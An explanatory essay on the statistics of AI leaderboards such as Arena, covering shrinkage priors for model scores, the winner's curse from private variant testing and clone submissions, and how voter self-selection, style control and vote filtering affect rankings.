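With the phantom, Milwaukee's chance of beating Colorado falls from 80% to 71%. Philadelphia also overtakes Toronto, although both teams played a full schedule. Shrinkage didn't change the order of Efron and Morris's baseball players, who had equal sample sizes, but they didn't play against each other. In a pairwise model, shrinkage also brings the opponents closer together, which reduces the credit for a hard schedule. This is probably why Toronto fell behind Philadelphia.

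### How far would an Arena score move?

Baseball needs so many dummy games because the teams are similar. AI models differ much more. The best prior strength is σ²/τ², as for board games, where σ is now the noise in one vote and τ the spread of true scores. Near even odds, n votes against opponents of known strength give a standard error of

2/√n logits, or about 347/√n points

so σ is 347 points. If true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, the best prior is worth 347²/100², or about 12 votes.

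A spread of 100 points is reasonable for Arena. On its text leaderboard of 427 models in November 2026, the model in 107th place scored 1,435 and the one in 316th place scored 1,271. These places are close to the upper and lower quartiles. If scores follow a bell curve, quartiles 164 points apart imply a standard deviation of about 122 points, and the best prior would then be worth only about 8 votes.

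The table assumes 100 points.

| Votes | Standard error of the plain score | Move toward the mean | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 55% | 74 |
| 50 | 49 | 19% | 44 |
| 100 | 35 | 11% | 33 |
| 300 | 20 | 4% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.1% | 3.5 |

Shrinkage reduces the error by a third at ten votes, by a tenth at fifty, and by less than 1% at 1,000, the minimum for a place on Arena's list. At 1,000 votes, a model 100 points above the mean would lose about one point.

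The leader on the November list scored 1,526 from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up scored 1,522 from 20,779. Adding 12 dummy votes at the median score of 1,358 would lower the leader's score by half a point and the runner-up's by a tenth of a point. Arena's threshold has already excluded the models whose scores dummy votes would have changed much.

### What the figure of 12 votes assumes

Uneven matches contain less information, so if a model faces only opponents 200 points weaker, the best prior is worth 16 or 17 votes instead of 12. Ties reduce that number, because counting them as half a win makes results less noisy. The leader has 4,273 votes, or 3,309 when Arena leaves out ties. At that rate of ties, 23%, the best prior is worth about 9 votes.

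The calculation also assumes that votes are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model. Bakshi and colleagues found that results varied more than these assumptions allow, by a factor of 1.71 in Arena's votes up to August 2024 and 1.13 in a smaller set from 2025. Multiplying by these factors gives a prior worth 21 or 14 votes. This correction is rough because some of the extra variation comes from the Bradley-Terry model fitting badly, which more votes wouldn't fix.

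Arena's weights can also make votes less informative. In the earlier example of an uneven schedule, 1,000 votes were worth only 360, so a prior of 12 evenly spread votes would equal about 33 real ones. Even that prior would move a score based on 1,000 votes by only 3%.

The published intervals suggest that the basic rule is about right. It predicts a margin of 10.4 points for the leader, which has 4,273 votes, and 23.8 for a model with 819 votes. Arena reports 10 and 21. The second model's rank spread is 225 to 295, while 12 dummy votes at the median would change its score by half a point.

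### Slices and small arenas

Shrinkage is more useful when a site divides its votes by language, topic or type of user, because some slices have few votes. In one slice of Arena's text leaderboard, the leader had 605 votes and many models had between 300 and 700, with margins of 22 to 32 points. Other slices are still large. The one for software and IT services had 3,086,586 votes on November 22, a third of the total (Arena, 2026).

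Pulling these scores toward the mean of all models would still do little, since 12 dummy votes are only 2% of the total for a model with 605 real ones. But we also have each model's overall score, which is a better guide to its score in a slice than the mean of all models. In this slice, most models with many votes scored within 20 points of their overall score. If such differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best prior is centered on the overall score and is worth 347²/20², or about 300 votes.

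This changes the top of the slice considerably.

| | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the slice | 605 | 2,927 |
| Score in the slice | 1,564 | 1,545 |
| Overall score | 1,526 | 1,522 |
| Slice score after 12 dummy votes at 1,358 | 1,560 | 1,544 |
| Slice score after 300 dummy votes at the overall score | 1,551 | 1,543 |

With the overall score as the prior mean, the leader's advantage shrinks from 19 points to about 8. (The overall score includes the slice's own votes, so this counts some votes twice, but the slice's votes are only a seventh of the leader's total.) This prior could understate the advantage of real specialists. A model that is 60 points better in one language than overall would lose about 20 of those points at 605 votes.

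A new arena with few votes has no overall score to shrink toward, but shrinking scores toward the mean matters more there. The wide interval for NVIDIA's model on RSI Arena implies a standard error of about 54 points. If true scores there also have a standard deviation of 100 points, the best estimate lies 22% of the way from the model's measured score to the mean. Arenas don't always add a prior that shrinks scores this way. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French site Compar:IA, fits the Bradley-Terry model without a penalty and only shifts the scores so that they average 1,000.

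### What should a new model's score move toward?

New models tend to be stronger than old ones. Two of the top five on November 22, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, had joined the text leaderboard in the last week of September. The mean of all models includes hundreds that these two have overtaken, so pulling a new model's score toward that mean penalizes it for being new. A model whose true score is 1,502 would lose 28 points at 50 votes if the prior mean were 1,358.

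The average of recent newcomers would be a better prior mean, but a rough one, because companies also keep releasing small, cheap models. For example, Arena added three of IBM's Granite 4.2 models in September 2026. In November, none of IBM's models scored above 1,340, which is below the median for all models.

A model's predecessor can be much more informative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 scored 1,504, 1,502 and 1,502, so predicting each new version's score from the last would have been wrong by at most two points. But this is only one family, and probably an unusually steady one. If new versions typically differ from their predecessors by 20 points, a prior based on the predecessor is again worth about 300 votes, so it would still matter well past Arena's threshold.

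The cost is in fairness. Suppose that two new models have each earned a plain score of 1,490 from 1,000 votes. One replaces a model that scored 1,500, and the other replaces one that scored 1,400. With 300 dummy votes at the predecessor's score, they get

(1,000 × 1,490 + 300 × 1,500) / 1,300 = 1,492

(1,000 × 1,490 + 300 × 1,400) / 1,300 = 1,469

On the November list, the first score would have earned 14th place and the second 52nd, although visitors liked the two models equally well. The second company could also avoid the penalty by releasing its model under a new name. It would be reasonable to use a laboratory's past record in a private forecast of its next model's quality, but it's hard to defend in a public contest, where companies expect the same votes to earn the same score. Adjusting board game ratings for complexity had a similar problem, since it gave two games with identical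 ratings different scores.

### Why the old version is an awkward yardstick

A predecessor is also the opponent for which Bradley-Terry scores are least reliable. Bakshi and colleagues compared how one-sided votes are between related and unrelated models. In 1.8 million Arena votes up to August 2024, votes between two versions of a model were as one-sided as Bradley-Terry would predict for a score gap 1.37 times as large. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. In the 2025 data, the three factors were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with wide margins of error.

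A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% chance of winning to 57%, and 70% to 76%. The better of two near-copies probably wins more consistently because they share most of their qualities, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Ties were also more common, making up 44% of votes between versions of a model, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs.

Correcting for this moved scores on the leaderboard by only 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. But the effect matters to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues checked the plain scores against votes held back from the fit, and found that they put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. Pulling the new model's score toward its predecessor's would make this error worse.

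Direct votes between the two versions work better than votes against other opponents. In simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points however many there were, because the error came from the statistical model. Direct votes may be hard to get on Arena, though, since Arena can retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears.

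### Estimating the voters as well

All of these priors treat every vote as equally reliable, but some Bayesian versions of the model also estimate each rater's reliability. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) assumes that a rater judges according to the Bradley-Terry model with some probability, called the rater's quality, and otherwise picks at random. If the better answer normally wins 70% of the time, a rater with a quality of 0.5 picks it 60% of the time.

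The method starts with rough estimates of the models' strengths and the raters' quality. It then calculates the probability that each vote was a real judgement, uses these probabilities as weights to update both sets of estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change. A prior on quality works like dummy votes for raters. It adds a few imaginary judgements to each person's record, so that three odd votes aren't enough to classify someone as a guesser.

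Aczel and colleagues tested the method on people's comparisons of compressed images. They drew new sets of raters at random from the real ones and checked how often the winner matched the winner of an official competition. With raters who had not passed a screening for eyesight and display quality, the method found the right winner 61% of the time, compared with 24% for a Bayesian model that treated all raters alike. With screened raters, the figures were 99.9% and 98.9%, so there was almost nothing left to gain. Agreement with the official order as a whole hardly changed in either case. (Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study.)

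The method needs several votes per person. It can't learn much about a visitor who votes once and leaves.

The method also estimates a rater's quality from their agreement with everyone else. Among the 62 unscreened raters, estimated quality correlated at 0.72 with how often a person agreed with the final ranking. This is sensible if people disagree because they are careless, but voters on an AI leaderboard may want different things. Suppose that 70 of 100 careful voters always prefer the more detailed answer and 30 always prefer the shorter one. With enough votes from each, the method would treat the 30 as guessers and give their votes almost no weight, so the estimated chance that the detailed answer wins would rise from 70% to nearly 100%.

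A mixture model would fit these voters better. It assumes several groups of voters, each with its own strengths for the AI models, and estimates the groups from the votes. But *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such mixtures as notoriously difficult to analyse, and the operators of a leaderboard using one would still have to decide how much each group should count.

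## Does the top model's score overstate how good it is?

Even with better priors and estimates of voters' reliability, the top model's score is too high on average, because we picked that model for its high score. Luck is about as likely to raise a model's score as to lower it, but the models whose scores it raises are more likely to come first. When several models are about equally good, luck largely decides which one leads. This bias is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it.

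The winner's curse comes from sampling error, so unlike selection bias, it shrinks as votes accumulate. But neither a plain score nor its confidence interval corrects for the winner's curse.

### The best of ten identical variants

Suppose a company tests ten variants of a model that all have a true score of 1,450. After 1,000 votes each, every score has a standard error of 11 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will average about 1,467, which is 17 points too high. The table gives the average excess for other numbers of identical variants and votes.

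| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Shrinking toward the mean of all models barely helps. Adding 12 dummy votes at 1,358, the median of Arena's November list, lowers the winner's score from 1,467 to 1,466. If we shrink toward the mean of the ten variants instead, the best prior is infinitely strong, because their true scores don't differ. This removes the excess by giving every variant their mean, which is 1,450 on average.

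Real variants differ a little. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best prior is equivalent to 347²/10², or about 1,200 votes. The winner's measured score is on average 23 points above the family's mean. Shrinkage keeps 1,000/2,200 of that lead, so about 10 points reflect a real advantage over the average variant and the other 12 or 13 are luck.

A correct prior removes the winner's curse because the Bayesian average already estimates how good variants from this family are, on average, when they measure 23 points above its mean. Picking the highest scorer uses only the scores, which the calculation has already taken into account. But the prior has to describe the set from which the company picked its winner. An outsider who sees only a score of 1,467 should estimate about 1,466 if the company tested one model, and 1,450 if it tested ten identical ones. If the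 company hides the other nine, the published figures are the same in both cases.

### Private testing on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Arena had let some companies test many unreleased variants and publish only the score they preferred. From battles collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories. (Several of the researchers, including the first two, worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their own models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.)

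To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing twenty, which are hard to reconcile.

In a test on the real site, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

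Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and that the actual gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and would fall to zero as new votes came in. It noted that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. It also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

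Arena is right about the simulation. A gain of 100 points from testing ten variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires a standard deviation of 27. At 1,000 votes, chance alone produces a standard deviation of only 11. The remaining spread would have to come from real differences between the variants, and a company that finds and releases a better variant has earned the higher score.

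Arena's own estimate is also about right, if it is based on 3,000 votes for each variant. The table above gives 14 points for 50 identical variants. Ties make votes less noisy, and if 35% of votes are ties, as Bakshi and colleagues found for unrelated models, the figure falls to between 11 and 12 points.

But Arena's description of such boosts as "minimal" is harder to accept. On the November list, first place was 34 points above the score that would have earned 14th, so an 11-point boost amounts to about four places. A company that stopped at 1,000 votes per variant would gain about 19 points.

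The overlapping intervals don't answer the criticism either. If two identical copies of a model have scores with standard errors of 11 points, the scores will differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Publishing only the higher score still raises the expected result by 6 points, even though the copies are equally good. The gap of 38 points between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real.

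### Why fresh votes work

In its reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release. The policy Arena published on April 30, 2026 extends this to any model that was tested anonymously and later released. Arena now marks such a model's score as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes, but no longer specifies how many.

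Fresh votes correct the overstatement where shrinkage fails because the luck in them is independent of the luck that led the company to choose this variant. An outsider doesn't need to know how many variants the company tested or how much they differed. A score computed only from fresh votes is right on average even after one vote, though it is noisy until more come in.

If the test votes still count, the excess fades more slowly. An excess of 17 points from 1,000 test votes would fall to about 6 after 2,000 fresh votes and to 1.5 after 10,000. Arena's policy doesn't specify whether the test votes stay in the score. Hays and colleagues say they must be left out for private testing to be harmless.

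The company must also be unable to choose again after release. Under Arena's policy, nobody can stop the test of a public model once it begins, and Arena publishes the result. If a company wants a score on the leaderboard before the model is generally available, it has to confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

Singh and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which Arena would publish every variant's score and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Outsiders could then see the scores of all a company's variants and shrink them toward their mean. Arena still lets a company test several variants privately and shares the results only with that company.

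Private tests also show a company what Arena's visitors ask, and fresh votes can't remove the advantage this gives. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% and 65.9% with it. Arena objected that an AI judge decides the results on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on human votes. The gain in human votes could therefore be a different size, but the objection is no reason to think there would be none.

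### How many hidden variants could explain a lead?

Without fresh votes, an outsider can still calculate how many hidden variants would make a lead unconvincing. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) assume that none of a company's variants is truly better than a given rival, and calculate how large a lead the best one would reach by luck 5% of the time. If we know the rival's score exactly and each variant's standard error is 11 points, that lead is 18 points for a single variant and 32 for the best of 27 independent ones.

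The calculation depends on how much luck the variants share. On a fixed test, they answer the same questions, and questions that suit one variant tend to suit the others, so picking the best one inflates the score less. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen tried, 27 related variants needed the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. Variants on Arena mostly face different prompts and voters. In 135,632 Arena votes, the errors in the scores of models from the same company had correlations between −0.05 and −0.02, practically zero. Each hidden variant therefore requires a larger correction on Arena than on a fixed test.

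In those votes, the first-placed model led by 2.47 standard errors. That passes the usual significance test for a single model but would not be convincing if the company had tried 27 variants. Most other gaps near the top were at most 1.4 standard errors, too small to be convincing even without hidden variants. Yang and Chen found the same on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their results on fixed tests. Of 394 leads over the next model down, 391 failed the significance test before any correction for selection. The 4-point lead on Arena's November list would also fail, at about 0.7 standard errors.

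### Clones in public

A company can also raise its chance of first place by openly submitting the same model several times under different names. The preliminary label doesn't prevent this, because every copy is public and keeps its score. Suppose ten companies have equally good models, so each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them submits five copies, there are 14 entries and its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

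Hays and colleagues call this the lottery ticket effect. They prove that under Arena's scoring method, submitting an extra copy is worthwhile whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning, provided there are enough models and votes. A copy also changes the competition every model faces, but they show that this effect is small.

A simulation measured the gain. It treated Arena's scores of January 1, 2026 as the true scores and generated new votes, using each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair of models. A single extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. The best models gained little, partly because they had few places left to climb.

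A proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models, and no model may score higher than any model its company ranked above it. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model, and the votes give the first-ranked copy 1,445 and the second 1,462. The rule lowers the second copy's score to 1,445. If the scores are reversed, both stand. Either way, the company's best score is that of its first-ranked copy, so submitting a second copy doesn't give it another chance to score high by luck.

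In the simulations, this nearly eliminated the gain from copies, though a few models still rose by about two places. It also brought the whole ranking closer to the true order, even when companies made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models.

The rule has weaknesses. A company might rank a weaker model first so that an unlucky score for a stronger one doesn't lower its score, for example because the weaker model could win among models with downloadable weights. Hays and colleagues also point out that companies could submit copies one after another, ranking each new copy above the earlier ones, until one got a lucky score. The rule can't correct for variants that a company tested and withdrew in private, since it only uses the scores of models on the list.

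### Correcting the leaders of fixed tests

Even if every company submitted one model and hid nothing, the top model on a long list would tend to have a score raised by luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates by how much on 14 benchmarks. Twelve score tasks directly, such as whether a system fixes a software bug, and the other two use ratings by an AI judge. None uses visitors' votes, so the sampling error comes from the choice of tasks.

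Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. They draw 268 problems at random, allowing repeats, and rank all 173 systems on this sample. The winner usually scores higher on the sample than on the full test, and the difference measures how much luck helps a winner. They average this difference over 5,000 samples and multiply the result by √(268/500), because a smaller sample is noisier than the full test.

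Samples of 500 would underestimate the winner's curse. Two equally good systems will get slightly different scores on the real test, and resampling treats that gap as a difference in quality. In smaller samples, the noise is large enough to outweigh the gap.

In the February 2026 results, two systems shared first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers both scores by 0.9 percentage points, to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a part of LiveBench with 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

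Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average absolute error from 2.38 points to 0.73. They also compared several corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks with known true scores.

| Correction | Winner's average excess (percentage points) | Winner's typical error (percentage points) |
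|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinking toward all systems | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Resampling as many tasks as the test has | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Resampling fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Splitting the tasks into halves | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage removed only 22% of the excess, while the method that Xu and colleagues recommend removed 85%. This is probably because the prior described all 173 systems, including many weak ones, while the winner was competing with a few close rivals. Arena's list has the same shape. A bell curve fitted to the middle half of the November scores would put the best of 427 models near 1,720, almost 200 points above the actual leader. The top models are bunched much more closely than this curve implies, so a prior based on it pulls the leader down too little.

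Resampling corrects only for competition among the systems on the list. Xu and colleagues warn that selective reporting can add further bias, which can't be estimated from a leaderboard's published results.

### Two votes out of 57,477

When the leaders are this close, very few votes can decide the order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, drops the most influential votes and recomputes all the scores to check the result. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, dropping two replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

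Both were votes in which the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence, because a vote moves a model's strength by roughly

(result − predicted chance of winning) / (sum of p × (1 − p) over the model's votes)

where p is again the predicted chance of winning each vote. If a model has 5,000 votes against even opponents, the sum is 1,250. Removing a loss that the model had a 90% chance of avoiding raises its strength by 0.9/1,250 logits, or about an eighth of a point. Two such votes can therefore reverse a gap of no more than a quarter of a point, which is far below the margin of error.

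The two votes were also chosen to have the largest possible effect on the ranking, and dropping two at random would almost never change the leader. The finding is better evidence that the two versions were practically tied than that Arena's votes were unusually unreliable. Dropping 17 of 109,892 NBA games likewise changed the top team.

MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and carefully chosen questions may explain this. But MT-bench compared only six models, so the gap between the top two may just have been wider.

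## Who votes on AI answers, and what does their self-selection distort?

The acquisition bias that raises BoardGameGeek's averages has no direct counterpart in Arena's blind votes. Arena picks the two models at random and hides their names, so a company's fans can't seek out its new model and praise it in the first week.

| Choice | Board game rater | Arena voter |
|---|---|---|
| Coming to the site | Decides for themselves | Decides for themselves |
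| The item | Picks a game, usually buys it and knows its name | Gets two unnamed models at random |
| The use | Plays it with people who agreed to play | Writes any prompt |
| Giving a verdict | Decides whether to rate | Decides whether to vote |

Three of the four choices remain with the voter, and any of them can introduce selection bias.

### Who visits

Between April 2023 and January 2024, Chiang and colleagues collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, or about 2.7 votes each, compared with about 46 ratings per user on BoardGameGeek. They expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, but didn't survey them. Arena's FAQ now lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users", without giving the share of each. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in the post *$100M in eight months* that the site had more than 10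 million visitors a month by June 2026. An audience that large probably includes many people who aren't hobbyists, but they may not be the ones who vote.

Researchers outside Arena can't check this, because its recent public data contain almost nothing about the voters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes, each with a time, a language and a task category but no voter identity. Language is therefore the only clue to who the voters are. In the early data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English. The two figures come from different years, and Arena's mix of languages may have changed since the early data.

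The leaderboard also counts votes rather than people. A visitor who votes 50 times has as much influence as 18 or 19 visitors who each cast the early average of 2.7 votes.

### What they ask

In *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Dunlap, Lu and colleagues examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day, and less than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. This variety makes it hard for a company to train a model on the exact questions.

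But many of the repeated prompts came from people testing models. Some visitors asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, especially when a new model came out. Others sent the same prompt to one pair of models after another. Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. Someone who uses a model at work to summarise contracts has little reason to send prompts like these.

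The mix of prompts matters because the gap between two models can depend heavily on the task. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. If 80% of prompts were about programming games and the rest about films, GPT-4 would win 88% overall, a lead of about 346 points. With the proportions reversed, it would win 62% and lead by 85 points. These are the two most extreme topics they reported, so realistic changes in the mix would have smaller effects.

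### Whether they vote

Angelopoulos counted more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes by June 2026. Many of the conversations were direct chats with no vote to cast, so the ratio of about one vote for every eight or nine conversations isn't a response rate. Arena's figures from April 2025 are a better indication. It had served "tens of millions of battle pairings" and received just over 3 million votes, which means visitors had voted on fewer than one pairing in five.

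If people stay silent mainly when two answers seem equally good, the votes exaggerate the gap between the models but still favour the right one. The distortion is worse if silence depends on which model people prefer. Suppose visitors are evenly split between A and B, but 12% of those who prefer A vote, compared with 10% of those who prefer B. A then wins 54.5% of the votes and leads by 32 points. In Meng's identity, this corresponds to a correlation of only 0.03 between preferring A and voting. Such a difference could arise if B's good answers tend to settle the question, so that satisfied visitors close the page without voting. Nobody has published data showing whether this happens.

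### An error that more votes don't reduce

Suppose that model A beats model B in 60% of votes by technical users and in 45% of votes by everyone else. If 80% of the voters are technical, A wins

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%

and leads by 49 points. But if only 30% of the target population is technical, A's share there is

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45% = 49.5%

so B is very slightly ahead. Nobody in this example votes carelessly or dishonestly. The order depends only on whether technical users make up more than a third of the people whose opinions count.

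The table shows what happens as votes accumulate, assuming that the sample matches the voters' average of 57%.

| Votes between A and B | A's share, with 95% margin | A's share after adding 12 dummy votes, half of them wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% ± 9.7 | 56.3% |
| 1,000 | 57% ± 3.1 | 56.9% |
| 10,000 | 57% ± 1.0 | 57.0% |

The interval still includes the target population's 49.5% with 100 votes but excludes it with 1,000, so the extra votes have increased confidence in a wrong answer. Dummy votes hardly change the result, and even an infinitely strong prior would only produce a tie, as it would for every other pair of models. The site could give technical and non-technical voters their proper weight if it could identify them, but Arena's public data don't include that information.

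### What changed in May 2026

In March 2026, Arena began an experiment that turned 10% of direct chats, in which people talk to a model they have picked, into battles between two random models. It added the votes from these battles to its rankings in May. Their prompts were longer and harder, and included more coding and more requests with detailed instructions. Arena expected the added votes to narrow the confidence intervals and change scores slightly.

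More votes narrow the intervals, but the scores also shift, partly because the votes now cover a different mix of people and prompts. A model that is good at coding can therefore score higher without having improved. The new mix may well be closer to ordinary use, since these people came to use a model rather than judge a contest. But Arena hasn't shown that either mix matches a particular target population.

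The new votes also treat indecision differently. In an ordinary battle, a tie counts as half a win for each side. In a battle inserted into a direct chat, the user can skip the vote, and Arena then discards the battle. Suppose that 35% of voters see no difference between two models and the rest favour A by 60 to 40. With the ties included, A's share is 56.5% and its lead is 45 points. Without them, A's share is 60% and its lead is 70 points, although people's opinions are the same. (This assumes that everyone who would have called a tie skips the vote.)

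Arena found two new biases in these votes. One favoured the model on the left, which makes the results less informative but doesn't favour any particular model, provided that each appears on the left half the time. The other favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. This is more serious because people had chosen that earlier model themselves, so the votes again depend partly on which models people choose to use.

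Suppose a model's chance of beating an equal rival rises from 50% to 55%, a gain of 35 points, when the battle follows a chat with a model from the same company. If this applies to 30% of a popular company's inserted battles and none of its rival's, the popular company's model gains about 10 points in those battles just because many people already use the company's products.

### Absorbing a bias in the regression

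Arena corrects for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry regression. In simplified form,

log-odds that the left model wins = left strength − right strength + position term + company term

The company term is positive if the left model is from the same company as the model in the earlier turns, negative if the right model is, and zero if both or neither are. The regression can separate the advantage of a shared company from a model's strength because the same model appears both with and without that advantage. If a model wins 55% of votes against equal opponents after a chat with its own company's model, and 50% after other chats, the company term captures the difference, so it doesn't affect the model's score.

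The term measures the advantage but does not identify its cause. A model may continue more smoothly from text that a related model wrote, or the people who chose that company may prefer its style. Removing both effects is reasonable if the ranking is meant to reflect the average visitor's opinion. The correction is exact only if the advantage is the same for every company.

Arena had already used this method for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for the length of an answer and for its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They measured length by

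(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. If the coefficient on this measure were 0.5 logits, an answer twice as long as its rival's would get an advantage of about 29 points, which the fit would subtract from the credit given to the model. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

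Li and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between answers may confound the result. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step will write longer answers and may also get more of them right. The length term then removes some credit the model deserves. The coefficients also depend on the setting. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected web search votes differently, and it went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for that leaderboard while it studied the effects.

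Style control doesn't correct for who votes. The length coefficient is an average of the voters' tastes, so a different group of voters would produce a different correction. Adding a simple term for the voter's occupation wouldn't help, because the occupation is the same for both answers and can't help predict which one wins. To correct for occupation, the regression would need to estimate a separate strength for every model in every occupational group, and Arena would need to know each voter's occupation.

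### Filtering votes

Arena also removes some votes before it fits the scores. In July 2025 it tightened its limits on repeated prompts, and it now caps the votes it keeps on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also filters out conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking its name, which account for fewer than 4% of votes. However, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that people can also recognise an anonymous model from its answers to ordinary prompts.

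Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It hasn't published the current test, but Chiang and colleagues described an early one. For each vote, they calculated how often earlier voters had given a result at least as favourable to the second model of the pair as this one. They then combined these probabilities across the user's votes and flagged the user if the combined result was too unlikely.

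With a strict threshold, the test caught 13 of 25 users whose prompts were meaningless or highly repetitive, and wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary users. With a looser threshold, it caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight ordinary users.

A test like this can't distinguish careless voters from those with unusual taste. Under the stricter threshold, four votes in a row for a model that only 10% of earlier voters had preferred could be enough to flag someone, whether that person is clicking at random or belongs to a minority that values something else in an answer. Removing voters with unusual taste makes the remaining votes more consistent but less representative.

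Chiang and colleagues also asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 battles for each of two pairs of models, checking facts as they went. Visitors agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. This is good evidence that most visitors vote seriously, but raters who agree on most battles can still produce very different scores. GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76% of the visitors' votes, 83% of one expert's and 89% of the other's, which correspond to leads of about 203, 269 and 370 points. The experts judged only visitors' prompts, so the comparison can't show whether those were the right prompts.

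### How much do voters disagree?

Preferences seem to differ by language. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, divided Arena votes by prompt language. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would favour opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs, this happened 42% to 47% of the time, mostly because English and non-English groups disagreed. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking on non-English prompts, although Opus was stronger overall.

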